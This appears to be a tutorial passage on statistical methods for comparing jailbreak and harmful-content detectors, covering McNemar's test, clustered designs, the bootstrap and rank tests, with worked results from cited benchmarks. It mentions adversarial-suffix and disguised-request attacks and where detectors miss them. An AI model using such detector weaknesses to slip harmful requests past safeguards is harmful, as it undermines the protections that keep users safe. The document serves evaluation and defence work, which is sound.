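# Statistical methods for comparing safety classifiers across evaluation conditions

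## What is being compared, and what counts as a replicate

A safety classifier, or detector, is a program that reads what a user sends to a language model, or what the model sends back, and flags harmful content and jailbreak attempts (prompts written to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse). Some detectors are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned for moderation. Others are probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of the model they protect. Companies also sell moderation as a service, and a general-purpose language model can be prompted to act as a detector. Evaluators compare detectors on prompts from different sources and under different limits, and one detector usually scores a few points higher than the others. It may be better, or the gap may come from the prompts, from a limit that happened to suit it, or from luck in a single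 training run. Statistical tests can help distinguish these explanations, but only if the evaluator knows what varied and how many times it varied.

### From a score to a decision

Most detectors give each prompt a score, which should be higher for harmful prompts than for benign ones, and flag the prompts that score above a threshold. Some evaluators use a fixed threshold. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on assessing risk while a model generates text, uses 0.5. Others derive the threshold from data. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), which tests jailbreak detectors that read a model's internals, scores a set of benign prompts and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them score above it. With 200 benign prompts and a share of 5%, ten score above the threshold.

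Four measures recur in the literature. Recall, also known as the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of harmful prompts flagged, FP is the number of benign prompts flagged, and FN is the number of harmful prompts missed. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect ranking.

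F1 depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in the test set, which matters for any comparison across sets of prompts. A detector with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, tested on 200 harmful and 800 benign prompts, flags 160 of the harmful ones, misses 40, and wrongly flags 40 benign ones, for an F1 of 80%. With the same benign prompts but only 40 harmful ones, it flags 32 harmful prompts, misses 8, and still wrongly flags 40 benign ones. Its F1 drops to 57%, although its recall and false-positive rate are unchanged.

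AUROC can also mislead because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's path through the model's layers with those of reference prompts, on Llama-2. For one family of attacks, which append an adversarial suffix to a harmful request, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 but a recall of only 11.4% at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. Most of the attacks scored higher than most benign prompts but just below the threshold. When the measured false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, recall rose from 11.4% to 100%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a related problem in which harmless updates to the underlying model change a probe's false-positive rate at its old threshold but have little effect on its AUROC. A claim that one detector beats another is therefore incomplete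 until the evaluator names the measure and, for everything except AUROC, the threshold.

### Data sources and budgets

A condition is one setting under which detectors meet, for example one data source at one budget.

A data source is the origin of a set of prompts, such as a benchmark, human writers, a generating model or a family of attacks. Model-generated prompts count as a different source from human-written ones, even on the same subject. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that synthetic text may lack the complexity and noise of real data. Fomin (2026) shows in *When Benchmarks Lie* how much the source can matter, using probes trained on a benchmark of 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996 on new prompts from datasets it had trained on, but 0.912 when each dataset in turn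 was held out of training and used for testing. This is partly because 11 of the datasets were wholly malicious or wholly benign, so a probe could do well by recognising the dataset without learning what an attack looks like.

A budget is a limit that the evaluator sets, and the word covers three quite different limits in this literature.

*Training examples.* Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, fine-tuned guard models that write out their reasoning before the verdict. Average F1 on safety benchmarks was 0.828 with 500 training examples, 0.842 with 5,000 and 0.841 with the full training set.

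The permitted false-positive rate sets each detector's threshold, and it can change the outcome of a comparison. Tehabsim and colleagues report results on Llama-2 for GradSafe, which compares gradients, and for a linear probe. At a permitted rate of 5%, the two detectors had nearly equal average recall over twelve attack families, 69.7% for GradSafe and 70.5% for the probe. At 1%, the probe led by 14 points, 36.3% to 22.0%.

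A detector that reasons before it answers can reach its output-token limit before it gives a score. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, capped three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) at 16 output tokens and got no valid score from any of them in 100 attempts each. Software may read the empty answer as a default score, and the evaluator then treats a missing answer as the detector's judgment. For o3, half of the benign prompts yielded a valid score at a cap of about 46 tokens, while harmful prompts with an adversarial suffix needed about 117. Sreedhar and colleagues cut reasoning from some 300 tokens to 15 with little loss of F1, but they did it by retraining the guard model on shorter reasoning, so their comparison is between separately trained detectors.

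### What a test reports

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that two detectors have the same true score and that chance produced the observed gap. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05, so even with a valid test they will find a difference between two equal detectors about one time in twenty. Statisticians call this a false positive or Type I error, and it is unrelated to a detector's false-positive rate.

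Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size. If a study has 30% power to detect a gap of 3 points, it will miss a real gap of that size 70% of the time, so a result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the detectors are equal. Effect size is how large the difference is, either in points or relative to the scatter. Cohen's *d*, a common measure of effect size, divides the difference between two means by the standard deviation, so a gap of 4 points between detectors whose runs have a standard deviation of 2 points gives *d* = 2. A p-value depends on both the size of the effect and the amount of data. With enough prompts, a gap of 0.2 points becomes statistically significant even though it is too small to matter in practice.

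The chance of a false positive grows with the number of tests. Comparing every pair of three detectors under four conditions takes twelve tests. If all the detectors were equal and the tests independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. This is the family-wise error rate. Corrections reduce it by setting a stricter threshold for each test. The simplest is Bonferroni's, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests (here giving about 0.004) and, as Leong notes, is valid however the tests depend on one another.

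Published safety work rarely uses statistical tests. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo et al., 2025) reviewed 40 papers on attack success rates (the share of attack prompts that draw a harmful answer from a model) and found statistical tests in about 5%, not counting two papers whose statistics served another purpose. Even 5% is an overestimate, because the two papers it counted report precision-recall analyses, which are not significance tests. The survey covers research on attacks against models, not research on detectors.

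### Prompts, sources and training runs

In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) distinguishes several questions that researchers tend to confuse: which of two trained classifiers will be more accurate on new examples, which of two learning algorithms will produce the more accurate classifier from a new training set, and which algorithm will do better in domains where it has not been tried. For detectors, answering these questions requires repeating the comparison across prompts, retrained detectors and data sources, respectively.

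If the claim is about new prompts from the same source, the prompt is the unit. This is the right unit for a company choosing between two finished products. The uncertainty can still be large. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), a critique of safety evaluation, puts commonly used sets of harmful prompts at 100 to 500 items. It calculates that 75 successful attacks in 150 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the true rate. More prompts narrow the interval, but by less than the raw count suggests when many of them come from one template.

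A claim about new sources needs data from many sources, because each source counts as one observation. Fomin's 105,000 prompts come from 18 datasets, two of them merged, so they provide only 17 observations for this purpose. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) counts correctly, using its eleven held-out sources as the data points when it relates an unfamiliar attack source's distance from the known ones to how often the detector catches it. The correlation is 0.98, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.00. A second split of the data gives almost the same figure, but the paper notes that this is not independent confirmation because both splits draw on the same pool. Even with more sources, nobody would know what population of future attacks the benchmarks represent, because researchers pick them for their availability.

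Claims about training methods cause the most trouble. A developer who writes that method A yields better detectors than method B is making a claim about the detectors other people will get when they run the methods again. Dietterich lists four sources of variation that a test has to deal with: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness inside the learning algorithm, and wrong labels. The size of the test set bears on the first and last, but measuring the other two requires training more than once.

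In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) trained one neural network for labelling words in text 100,000 times on each of seven tasks, using different random seeds. For each task, they split the resulting models into two groups of 50,000 and treated the groups as if they came from different methods. They then compared single models across the groups on a fixed test set, using a standard significance test at the 0.05 level. Because the methods were identical, about 5% of comparisons should have been significant, but the actual share ranged from 10.7% to 34.5% depending on the task. Picking the best of 50 models on separate development data before the comparison reduced the share only slightly, to between 9.4% and 29.1%. Two models trained with different seeds can really differ in accuracy on new text, so the test was not at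 fault. The mistake is to attribute that difference to the method.

A larger test set does not reduce the variation that comes from training. Suppose a detector's recall is about 80% and varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. An evaluator who trains it once and tests it on 1,000 independent harmful prompts has one replicate of training, and the standard error from the prompts is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.3 points. Using 10,000 prompts reduces that error to 0.4 points but leaves the 2 points from training unchanged. Only more training runs reduce the training error, and averaging over three runs brings it down to 2/√3, or about 1.2 points.

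A replicate is an independent repetition of the whole setting, with a new training run, a new seed and a new sample of training data. *RealGuard* (2026), a study of guard models, comes close to this by treating each of three training runs as a single observation, its mean F1, in its tests. Much of the variation that papers report as "across runs" comes from repeating only part of the setting. Sreedhar and colleagues average their main results over four generations per prompt, which measures how much one trained model's answers vary. They separately report results on four random training subsets, which do involve retraining. *TRACE* uses three seeds that change the data split and the detector's training but reuses one learned representation, so the spread across seeds doesn't reflect the whole pipeline, as the paper acknowledges.

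A seed can also change several things at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. In the released version of MTK, one seed sets the reference prompts, the attack prompts and the final classifier. Tehabsim and colleagues found that recall on the suffix attacks against the model Mistral ranged from 0 to 100% across seeds. They had to redraw only the reference prompts, with the rest fixed, to learn that these alone could produce the full range. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that data sampling, initialisation and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) all affect results markedly. Changing the seed but not the training data will usually understate how much a retrained detector can differ.

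### An invented grid

The numbers below are invented. They describe three detectors, A, B and C, which an evaluator trains on 100 or 1,000 examples from a data source and tests on fresh prompts from the same source. Each entry is the mean F1, in percent, over three training runs, each with a new seed and a new data sample. The standard deviation between runs is 2 points for every entry.

| Data source | Training examples | A | B | C |
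|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 100 | 78 | 72 | 70 |
| Human-written | 1,000 | 84 | 82 | 80 |
| Synthetic | 100 | 66 | 70 | 62 |
| Synthetic | 1,000 | 74 | 83 | 71 |

The factors are the variables that the evaluator sets, here the detector, the data source and the number of training examples. A cell is one combination of their levels, such as detector B on synthetic data with 100 examples. The grid has twelve cells with three training runs each, or 36 runs in total. Averaged over the four conditions, B scores 76.75 and A scores 75.5, but at both training budgets A has the higher mean on human-written data and B has the higher mean on synthetic data. This pattern is called a crossover, an interaction in which the better detector changes with the condition.

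A standard deviation of two points between training runs is a fairly high assumption. *ExpGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for specialised domains, reports standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.0 F1 points over three training runs on its two test collections for harmful responses. The three runs per cell are evidence about what would happen if somebody retrained A, B and C on these two sources. With only two sources, the grid provides almost no evidence about a third.

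## Comparing detectors on the same prompts

Often the detectors in a comparison will not be retrained, and the evaluator can run all of them on the same prompts. Each prompt then acts as a block, a unit on which the evaluator measures every detector. Every detector faces the same hard prompts, so none is at a disadvantage from being given a harder set. Several tests use this pairing, and an evaluator who ignores it can miss a real difference between detectors.

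### McNemar's test

Suppose that detectors A and B read the same 1,000 harmful prompts, with these invented results:

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 765 | 60 |
| A misses | 35 | 140 |

A's recall is 82.5% and B's is 80.0%. The detectors agree on 905 prompts, so only the 95 prompts on which they disagree help decide which is better. If the true recalls were equal, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B. Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947.

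The exact version of the test uses the binomial distribution to calculate the probability that 95 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 60 to 35, which is about 0.013. The chi-squared version approximates this. If *b* is the number of prompts that only A catches and *c* the number that only B catches, the statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*), here 25² / 95 = 6.58. Compared with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, this gives p = 0.010. This p-value is slightly too small because counts are whole numbers, while the chi-squared curve is smooth. A continuity correction subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which gives 24² / 95 = 6.06 and a p of about 0.014.

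The choice of test version matters more when the detectors disagree on few prompts. If A alone catches nine prompts and B alone catches two, the uncorrected statistic gives p = 0.035, but the exact test gives p = 0.065. With five or fewer disagreements, the exact p-value cannot fall below 0.05, even if the same detector catches the prompt in every one.

Pairing matters a lot in the example. An evaluator who treated the 825 and 800 catches out of 1,000 as results from two separate samples would get p = 0.15 and report no significant difference.

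The number of agreements affects the size of the gap but not the p-value. If the evaluator added 9,000 easy prompts that both detectors catch, the statistic would stay at 6.06, but the gap in recall would shrink from 2.5 points to 0.25. The gap and its confidence interval, here 0.6 to 4.4 points, are therefore worth reporting next to the p-value.

### Prompts that share a request

McNemar's test assumes that the prompts are independent. Jailbreak collections often violate this assumption because researchers disguise the same harmful request in many ways. If A detects the request and B does not, A may also correctly classify most of the disguised versions that B misses, and the test treats each one as independent evidence that A is better.

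The design effect is the factor by which this dependence multiplies the variance of an estimate. For groups of *m* prompts whose results have a within-group correlation of ρ, it equals 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Nine versions of each request with a correlation of 0.1 give a design effect of 1.8. If that applied to the difference between A and B, the corrected statistic would be 6.58 / 1.8 = 3.65, and p would rise from 0.010 to about 0.056. The interval for the gap would widen to (−0.1, 5.1) points.

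*Analysis of clustered matched-pair data* (Durkalski et al., 2003) gives a clustered form of McNemar's test that estimates the dependence from the results. For each base request, the evaluator subtracts the number of prompts that only B catches from the number that only A catches. When every request has the same number of prompts, the statistic is the square of the sum of these differences, divided by the sum of their squares. If each request has only one prompt, each disagreement adds 1 to the denominator and the formula reduces to 25² / 95. But if only A catches four versions of one request and only B catches none, that request adds 16 to the denominator, where four unrelated prompts would add 4. If the denominator came to 171, the statistic would be 625 / 171 = 3.65, the same as with a design effect of 1.8.

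The design effect for the difference between two detectors' recalls can differ from the design effect for a single detector's recall. A request that is hard for both detectors makes each recall less certain, but its effect largely cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one recall from the other.

### F1 and other composite measures

McNemar's test compares two detectors' recall when applied to harmful prompts, and their false-positive rates when applied to benign ones. F1 combines both kinds of error in a ratio, so comparing F1 scores requires another method.

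Evaluators usually compare two detectors' F1 scores with a paired version of the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. The evaluator draws prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, keeping both detectors' verdicts with each prompt. The evaluator then computes both F1 scores on the new set, records the difference, and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval, and if it excludes zero, the gap is significant at the 0.05 level. Drawing harmful and benign prompts separately keeps their proportions fixed. If prompts share base requests, the evaluator should draw base requests and include all the prompts for each.

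Suppose we also run A and B on 1,000 benign prompts. Both wrongly flag 15, A alone flags another 35, and B alone flags another 5. A's F1 is then 88.0% and B's is 87.9%. A normal approximation to the bootstrap puts the interval for the gap at about −1.2 to 1.4 points, so the F1 scores do not differ significantly. However, McNemar's test shows that A catches more harmful prompts and also raises more false alarms on the benign ones (p < 0.0001 for the false alarms). These differences offset each other in F1, so a company that cares more about one kind of error than the other would want to see both results.

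A paired permutation test gives a p-value for the same F1 gap. Its logic goes back to Ronald Fisher's *The Design of Experiments* (1935). If the two detectors were interchangeable, it would not matter which detector gave which verdict. The evaluator therefore swaps the two verdicts on each prompt with probability 1/2, recomputes the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the observed gap. For recall, this reproduces McNemar's exact test, because swapping two identical verdicts changes nothing.

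### More than two detectors

With three or more detectors, an evaluator can begin with an overall test, a single test of whether any of them differ. For yes-or-no verdicts, the standard one is Cochran's Q, which William Cochran published in 1950 as an extension of McNemar's test. Let *k* be the number of detectors, *nⱼ* the number of prompts that detector *j* catches, *rᵢ* the number of detectors that catch prompt *i*, and *N* the total number of catches. Then

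Q = (*k* − 1)(*k* Σ*nⱼ*² − *N*²) / (*kN* − Σ*rᵢ*²),

which the evaluator compares with a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. For two detectors it equals the uncorrected McNemar statistic.

Suppose a third detector, C, catches 810 of the 1,000 harmful prompts. All three detectors catch 740 prompts and all three miss 120. Of the other 140 prompts, 65 are caught by exactly one detector and 75 by exactly two. The catches total 825 + 800 + 810 = 2,435, the sum of the squared *nⱼ* is 1,976,725 and the sum of the squared *rᵢ* is 7,025. Q is therefore 1,900 / 280 = 6.79, with p = 0.034. As with two detectors, prompts on which all three agree add nothing to the numerator or denominator of Q.

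Repeated-measures ANOVA (analysis of variance) makes the same comparison for scores of any kind, such as a harm rating between 0 and 1. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes it for language models that answer the same questions, and the method also applies to detectors that read the same prompts. It treats each score as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the detector, an effect of the prompt and a remainder. The statistic F is the variation between detectors divided by the remaining variation, after each is divided by its degrees of freedom. The test gets its power from removing the prompt effect first. For A, B and C, F is 3.40 with p = 0.034, almost the same p-value as for Cochran's Q. An ordinary ANOVA that ignores which verdicts belong to which prompt gives F = 1.04 and p = 0.36. With only two detectors,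 F is the square of the paired t statistic.

The gain is smaller on real data. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The repeated-measures ANOVA gave p = 0.0005, against 0.013 for an ANOVA that didn't account for which question each answer came from. Because each answer was either right or wrong, he checked the result with Friedman's test, which ranks the models within each question, and again got p = 0.0005. On right-or-wrong scores, Friedman's test with the usual correction for ties is the same as Cochran's Q.

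An overall test also limits false positives. In a simulation of four equally good models on 400 shared questions, running all six pairwise tests at the 0.05 level produced at least one false positive in 19% of 2,000 repetitions, compared with 5% for the ANOVA. The 19% is lower than the 26% expected from six independent tests because the pairs share models, which makes their results correlated.

Repeated-measures ANOVA assumes that the difference between two detectors varies across prompts by about the same amount for every pair of detectors. Comparing two versions of one guard model, which agree on most prompts, with an unrelated detector would break this assumption, and the p-value would then need a correction. If several prompts share a base request, the analysis needs a mixed model, which separately estimates the variation between requests and between prompts within a request. Both terms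 are necessary. When Mandujano Reyes included only the subject of each question but not the question itself, the standard error of the difference between two models rose from 0.0130 to 0.0157, and most of the benefit of pairing disappeared.

### Testing the five leaders in BELLS-O

The fullest use of these tests on detectors is in *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 detectors from 17 developers. It covers guard models, moderation services and prompted language models. For ordinary content moderation, the benchmark has one set of 1,100 harmful user prompts and another of 1,000 harmful exchanges between a user and a model. On each set, Waibl and colleagues ran McNemar's test on all ten pairs of the five detectors with the highest recall. They used the exact version when a pair disagreed on fewer than 25 items and the continuity-corrected version otherwise. To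 account for the ten comparisons, they divided the 0.05 significance threshold by ten, to 0.005.

On the user prompts, the leader was Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard model from Alibaba, with a recall of 94.9%. It compared with the other four as follows:

| Other detector | Recall | Only Qwen3Guard catches | Only the other catches | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 92.9% | 34 | 12 | 0.002 |
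| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 93.1% | 29 | 9 | 0.002 |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9% | 46 | 25 | 0.018 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 40 | 23 | 0.044 |

Only the first two differences pass the threshold of 0.005. PolyGuard-Qwen and Ministral 3B have the same recall, but only PolyGuard-Qwen is significantly worse than the leader, Qwen3Guard. Ministral 3B disagrees with Qwen3Guard on 71 prompts, while PolyGuard-Qwen disagrees with it on only 46, so a net gap of about the same size is weaker evidence of a real difference for Ministral 3B. None of the six pairs among the other four detectors differed significantly.

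On the exchanges, the five leading detectors had recall between 94.3% and 96.1%. None of the ten pairs differed significantly, but this does not show that the detectors are equal. Ministral 3B was 0.3 points ahead of Qwen3Guard, with an interval from 1.2 points behind to 1.8 points ahead. Ministral also wrongly flagged 6.9% of the benign exchanges, while Qwen3Guard flagged none, a difference that would not show up in a test on harmful prompts.

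Waibl and colleagues picked the five leading detectors from the same results they then tested. Dividing the threshold by ten guarantees a family-wise error rate of 5% only if the evaluator chose the ten pairs in advance. To cover every pair the data might have selected, a correction would have to count all 276 pairs among the 24 detectors, which would lower the threshold to about 0.0002. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that neither of the two significant differences would be significant at that threshold.

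The two findings may still be true. Choosing the highest scorers pushes their scores together. If 24 detectors were equally good and their errors independent, the gap between the best and fifth-best scores would on average be about half the gap between the best and worst of five detectors chosen in advance, so the procedure would produce fewer false differences than its threshold allows. Selection is a bigger problem for the estimated gaps, because the detector at the top of a table is usually there partly through luck and its lead will tend to shrink on new prompts. The cut-off at five is also arbitrary. The sixth detector, a smaller version of Qwen3Guard, had a recall of 92.7%, only 0.2 points below PolyGuard-Qwen, but was left out of the tests. Picking the leaders on half of the prompts and testing them on the other half would remove the selection problem but widen the intervals.

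Shared requests matter most in the benchmark's jailbreak data, which consist of four sets. Waibl and colleagues built one of them by disguising each of 620 harmful requests in nine ways. The median design effect for a detector's recall on this set was 1.8. Another set, BET, applies hundreds of combinations of jailbreak techniques to only ten harmful requests, and its design effect was about 53. Because each request has about 820 versions, a correlation of only about 0.06 is enough to produce this design effect under the formula above. BET's roughly 8,200 harmful prompts give about as precise an estimate of a detector's recall as 155 independent prompts would.

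The paper uses these design effects to widen the confidence intervals for individual detectors, and uses the clustered test of Durkalski and colleagues to compare pairs. It compares mean recall over the four jailbreak sets, again for the ten pairs among five leading detectors. All ten pairs differed significantly when clustering was ignored. After accounting for clustering, the gaps between gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Flash (1.3 points, p = 0.042) and between GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-120b (0.9 points, p = 0.012) were no longer significant. The other eight gaps ranged from 1.4 to 8.3 points, with p-values far below the threshold.

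Even the clustered p-values should be treated with some caution, because ten requests are very few for estimating how much results vary between requests. A permutation test on BET alone that swapped two detectors' verdicts for whole requests would have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements, so its two-sided p-value could not fall below about 0.002.

In the jailbreak comparison, Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, had significantly higher recall than each of the other four detectors, averaging 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the benign prompts. Most of these were harmless requests disguised in the same ways as the attacks. Testing only on harmful prompts would miss these false positives and favor any detector that flags nearly everything.

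A paired test also needs a verdict from both detectors on each prompt. Waibl and colleagues excluded replies with no readable verdict, which made up a quarter of the replies from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on the jailbreak and prompt-injection sets. The larger gpt-oss-120b had 18.5 points higher recall on jailbreaks, but the gap fell to 11.1 points when the researchers counted written refusals as flags. Both gaps are overwhelmingly significant, so the p-values can't be used to decide which way of counting is right.

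### Pooling harmful and benign prompts

Some studies apply McNemar's test to accuracy on harmful and benign prompts together. A disagreement then means that one detector is right and the other wrong, whether the error is a false positive or a false negative.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, did this for ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Ten models form 45 pairs, so the threshold was 0.05 / 45, or 0.0011. Correcting for all 45 also accounts for choosing the top model after seeing the results. The top model, again a version of Qwen3Guard, had an accuracy of 85.3% and differed from each of the other nine with p < 0.001. The runner-up, WildGuard, reached 82.8%. Their confidence intervals overlap (83.4% to 87.1% and 80.8% to 84.8%), but this doesn't rule out a significant difference, because Young computed each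 interval for one model alone, which ignores the pairing. A gap of 2.5 points on 1,445 prompts can give p < 0.001 if the two models disagree on no more than about 120 of them.

Most of the prompts, 1,300 of them, came from public collections. Young wrote the other 145 for the study, many of them presenting a harmful request as business or research. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Qwen3Guard was therefore about 16 points less accurate than Granite Guardian on the new prompts, although it was 30 points more accurate overall. McNemar's test cannot assess the drops, because the public and new prompts are not paired. Each accuracy on the 145 new prompts has a margin of error of about 8 points.

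The public set also has a larger share of benign prompts, about 500 of 1,300, compared with only 10 of 145 in the new set. (The paper's counts by source add up to 1,545, so its exact mix is unclear, but its reported accuracies fit these totals.) Accuracy on the new prompts is therefore almost the same as recall, while accuracy on the public prompts also depends heavily on how often a detector classifies benign prompts correctly.

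Young reports accuracy separately for harmful and benign prompts, which allows a rough correction. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so its drop is real. Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta, had a reported drop of 26 points, but it caught 21% to 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% to 27% of the harmful new ones, which is no clear drop. Its accuracy on the public set was higher because it rarely flags anything and that set contains many benign prompts.

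Pooling can also hide large differences. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines whether low-compute classifiers based on word and character frequencies can replace neural networks as jailbreak detectors. The researchers ran McNemar's exact test on 30 pairs of detectors, and 29 had p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. The exception (p = 0.076) compared Mamba-130M, a small neural network that the researchers had fine-tuned, with Meta's PromptGuard on 3,296 prompts, of which only 100 were benign. Only Mamba-130M was right on 59 of the prompts, and only PromptGuard was right on 81.

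However, PromptGuard had flagged every benign prompt, and Mamba had correctly passed 58 of them. So 58 of Mamba's 59 wins came from benign prompts, and all 81 of PromptGuard's came from attacks. Testing benign prompts and attacks separately would have shown large differences in opposite directions. The researchers warn that the two detectors are not interchangeable.

Some of the p-values in these comparisons are below 10⁻³⁰⁰. On 5,924 prompts from a mixture of nine public sources, Mamba alone was right on 1,962 and WildGuard alone on 130. Such small p-values assume that the prompts are independent, which is doubtful for collections that reuse attack templates. The finding that Mamba was right more often depends less on this assumption. Even a design effect of 53 would only reduce the uncorrected McNemar statistic from 1,604 to 30, which still gives a p-value below 10⁻⁷.

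Evidence of a difference is more fragile when two detectors have similar accuracy. On the same prompts, LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees, was right on 94 that a simpler word-based classifier got wrong, and the reverse was true for 54 (p = 0.0013). The difference of 40 prompts amounts to 0.7 points of accuracy, and a design effect of 1.8 would raise p to about 0.014.

### Fixed detectors, sampled prompts

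All of these tests treat the prompts as a random sample and the detectors as fixed. A small p-value supports the claim that these detectors would also differ on further prompts of the same kind, but the tests can't show whether the prompts favour one detector. In the first run of BELLS-O, Ministral 3B had a recall of about 97% and won by a wide margin. The researchers grew suspicious because Mistral makes Ministral and a Mistral model had also generated the synthetic prompts. After they had another model paraphrase those 380 prompts, Ministral's recall fell to about 94%, while no other detector's score changed materially. This 3-point drop is larger than any gap among the top five detectors on the final version of that set.

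Repeating the test on the same detectors adds little information. Waibl and colleagues ran the content-moderation comparison five times, mostly at a temperature of 0 (which makes a language model's answers least random), and every McNemar verdict was the same each time. These repetitions measure how consistently a trained detector answers, not how much retraining would change its answers.

A commercial detector may change between runs. Over two runs about six months apart, Lakera Guard's recall on the exchanges rose by 7.8 points, most likely because the vendor had updated it. GPT-5.2's recall on the user prompts fell by 4.3 points, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

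A classifier's significant lead can disappear on prompts from new sources. LightGBM outperformed the word-based classifier, with an F1 of 0.968, when the test prompts came from the same sources as the training data. When Majhi and colleagues trained both classifiers on four of the sources and tested them on the other five, LightGBM's F1 was 0.412 and the word-based classifier's was 0.424.

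## Comparing detectors across data sources with rank tests

When a claim is about new sources, each source counts as one observation, and the evidence is usually a table with one row per benchmark and one column per detector. The standard tests for such a table replace the scores in each row with ranks before combining the rows.

### Why evaluators rank within each benchmark

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, gives three objections to averaging the difference between two detectors over the benchmarks and running a paired t-test instead of a rank test. Scores from different data sets may not share a common scale, in which case their average means little. One extreme data set can dominate the average and inflate the standard error. With fewer than about 30 data sets, the t-test also requires the differences to be normally distributed, which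 is nearly impossible to check in so small a sample.

Scale is a serious problem for detectors because F1 depends on the share of harmful prompts and benchmarks vary greatly in difficulty. When Fomin held out one dataset at a time, his main probe correctly classified 42.8% of the prompts in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 99.6% of those in Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions. A two-point drop in accuracy would barely change the number of errors on HarmBench but would multiply it by six on Dolly.

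Ranking removes differences in scale between benchmarks. On each benchmark, the best detector gets rank 1 and the next rank 2, and tied detectors each get the average of the ranks they occupy. Every benchmark then has equal weight, whatever its size or difficulty. Demšar accepts averaging raw scores across closely related data sets, such as records of one disease from several institutions, so a group of benchmarks built to a single protocol might not need ranking.

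### The Friedman test

Milton Friedman, better known as an economist, published the standard overall test for ranks in 1937, as an alternative to analysis of variance for scores that may not be normally distributed. Each benchmark is a block. With *N* benchmarks and *k* detectors, the evaluator ranks the detectors within each benchmark and computes *Rⱼ*, the mean rank of detector *j*. If the detectors were equivalent, every order would be equally likely on every benchmark, and the mean ranks would all lie near (*k* + 1)/2. The statistic measures how far they spread around that value:

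χ² = 12*N* / (*k*(*k* + 1)) × [Σ*Rⱼ*² − *k*(*k* + 1)²/4]

The evaluator compares the Friedman statistic with a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. If there are ties, the evaluator first divides the statistic by 1 − Σ(*t*³ − *t*) / (*Nk*(*k*² − 1)), where *t* is the number of detectors in each tie.

Iman and Davenport showed in 1980 that the chi-squared version is conservative, meaning that it rejects the null hypothesis too rarely. Their correction converts the statistic into

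F = (*N* − 1)χ² / (*N*(*k* − 1) − χ²),

which follows approximately an F distribution with *k* − 1 and (*k* − 1)(*N* − 1) degrees of freedom.

Dividing χ² by its largest possible value, *N*(*k* − 1), gives Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no stable order across blocks) to 1 (the same order in every block). *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) ranks 38 language models on each of 100 prompts and reports W as an effect size alongside the Friedman test. This is good practice because, with 100 blocks, even a weakly consistent order can be statistically significant.

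A significant Friedman test means at least one detector differs from the others. Identifying which one requires a post-hoc comparison, such as the Nemenyi test.

### Three p-values for the invented grid

In the invented grid of detectors A, B and C, each of the four conditions can serve as a block. The ranks of the mean F1 scores are:

| Condition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, 100 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 |
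| Human-written, 1,000 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 |
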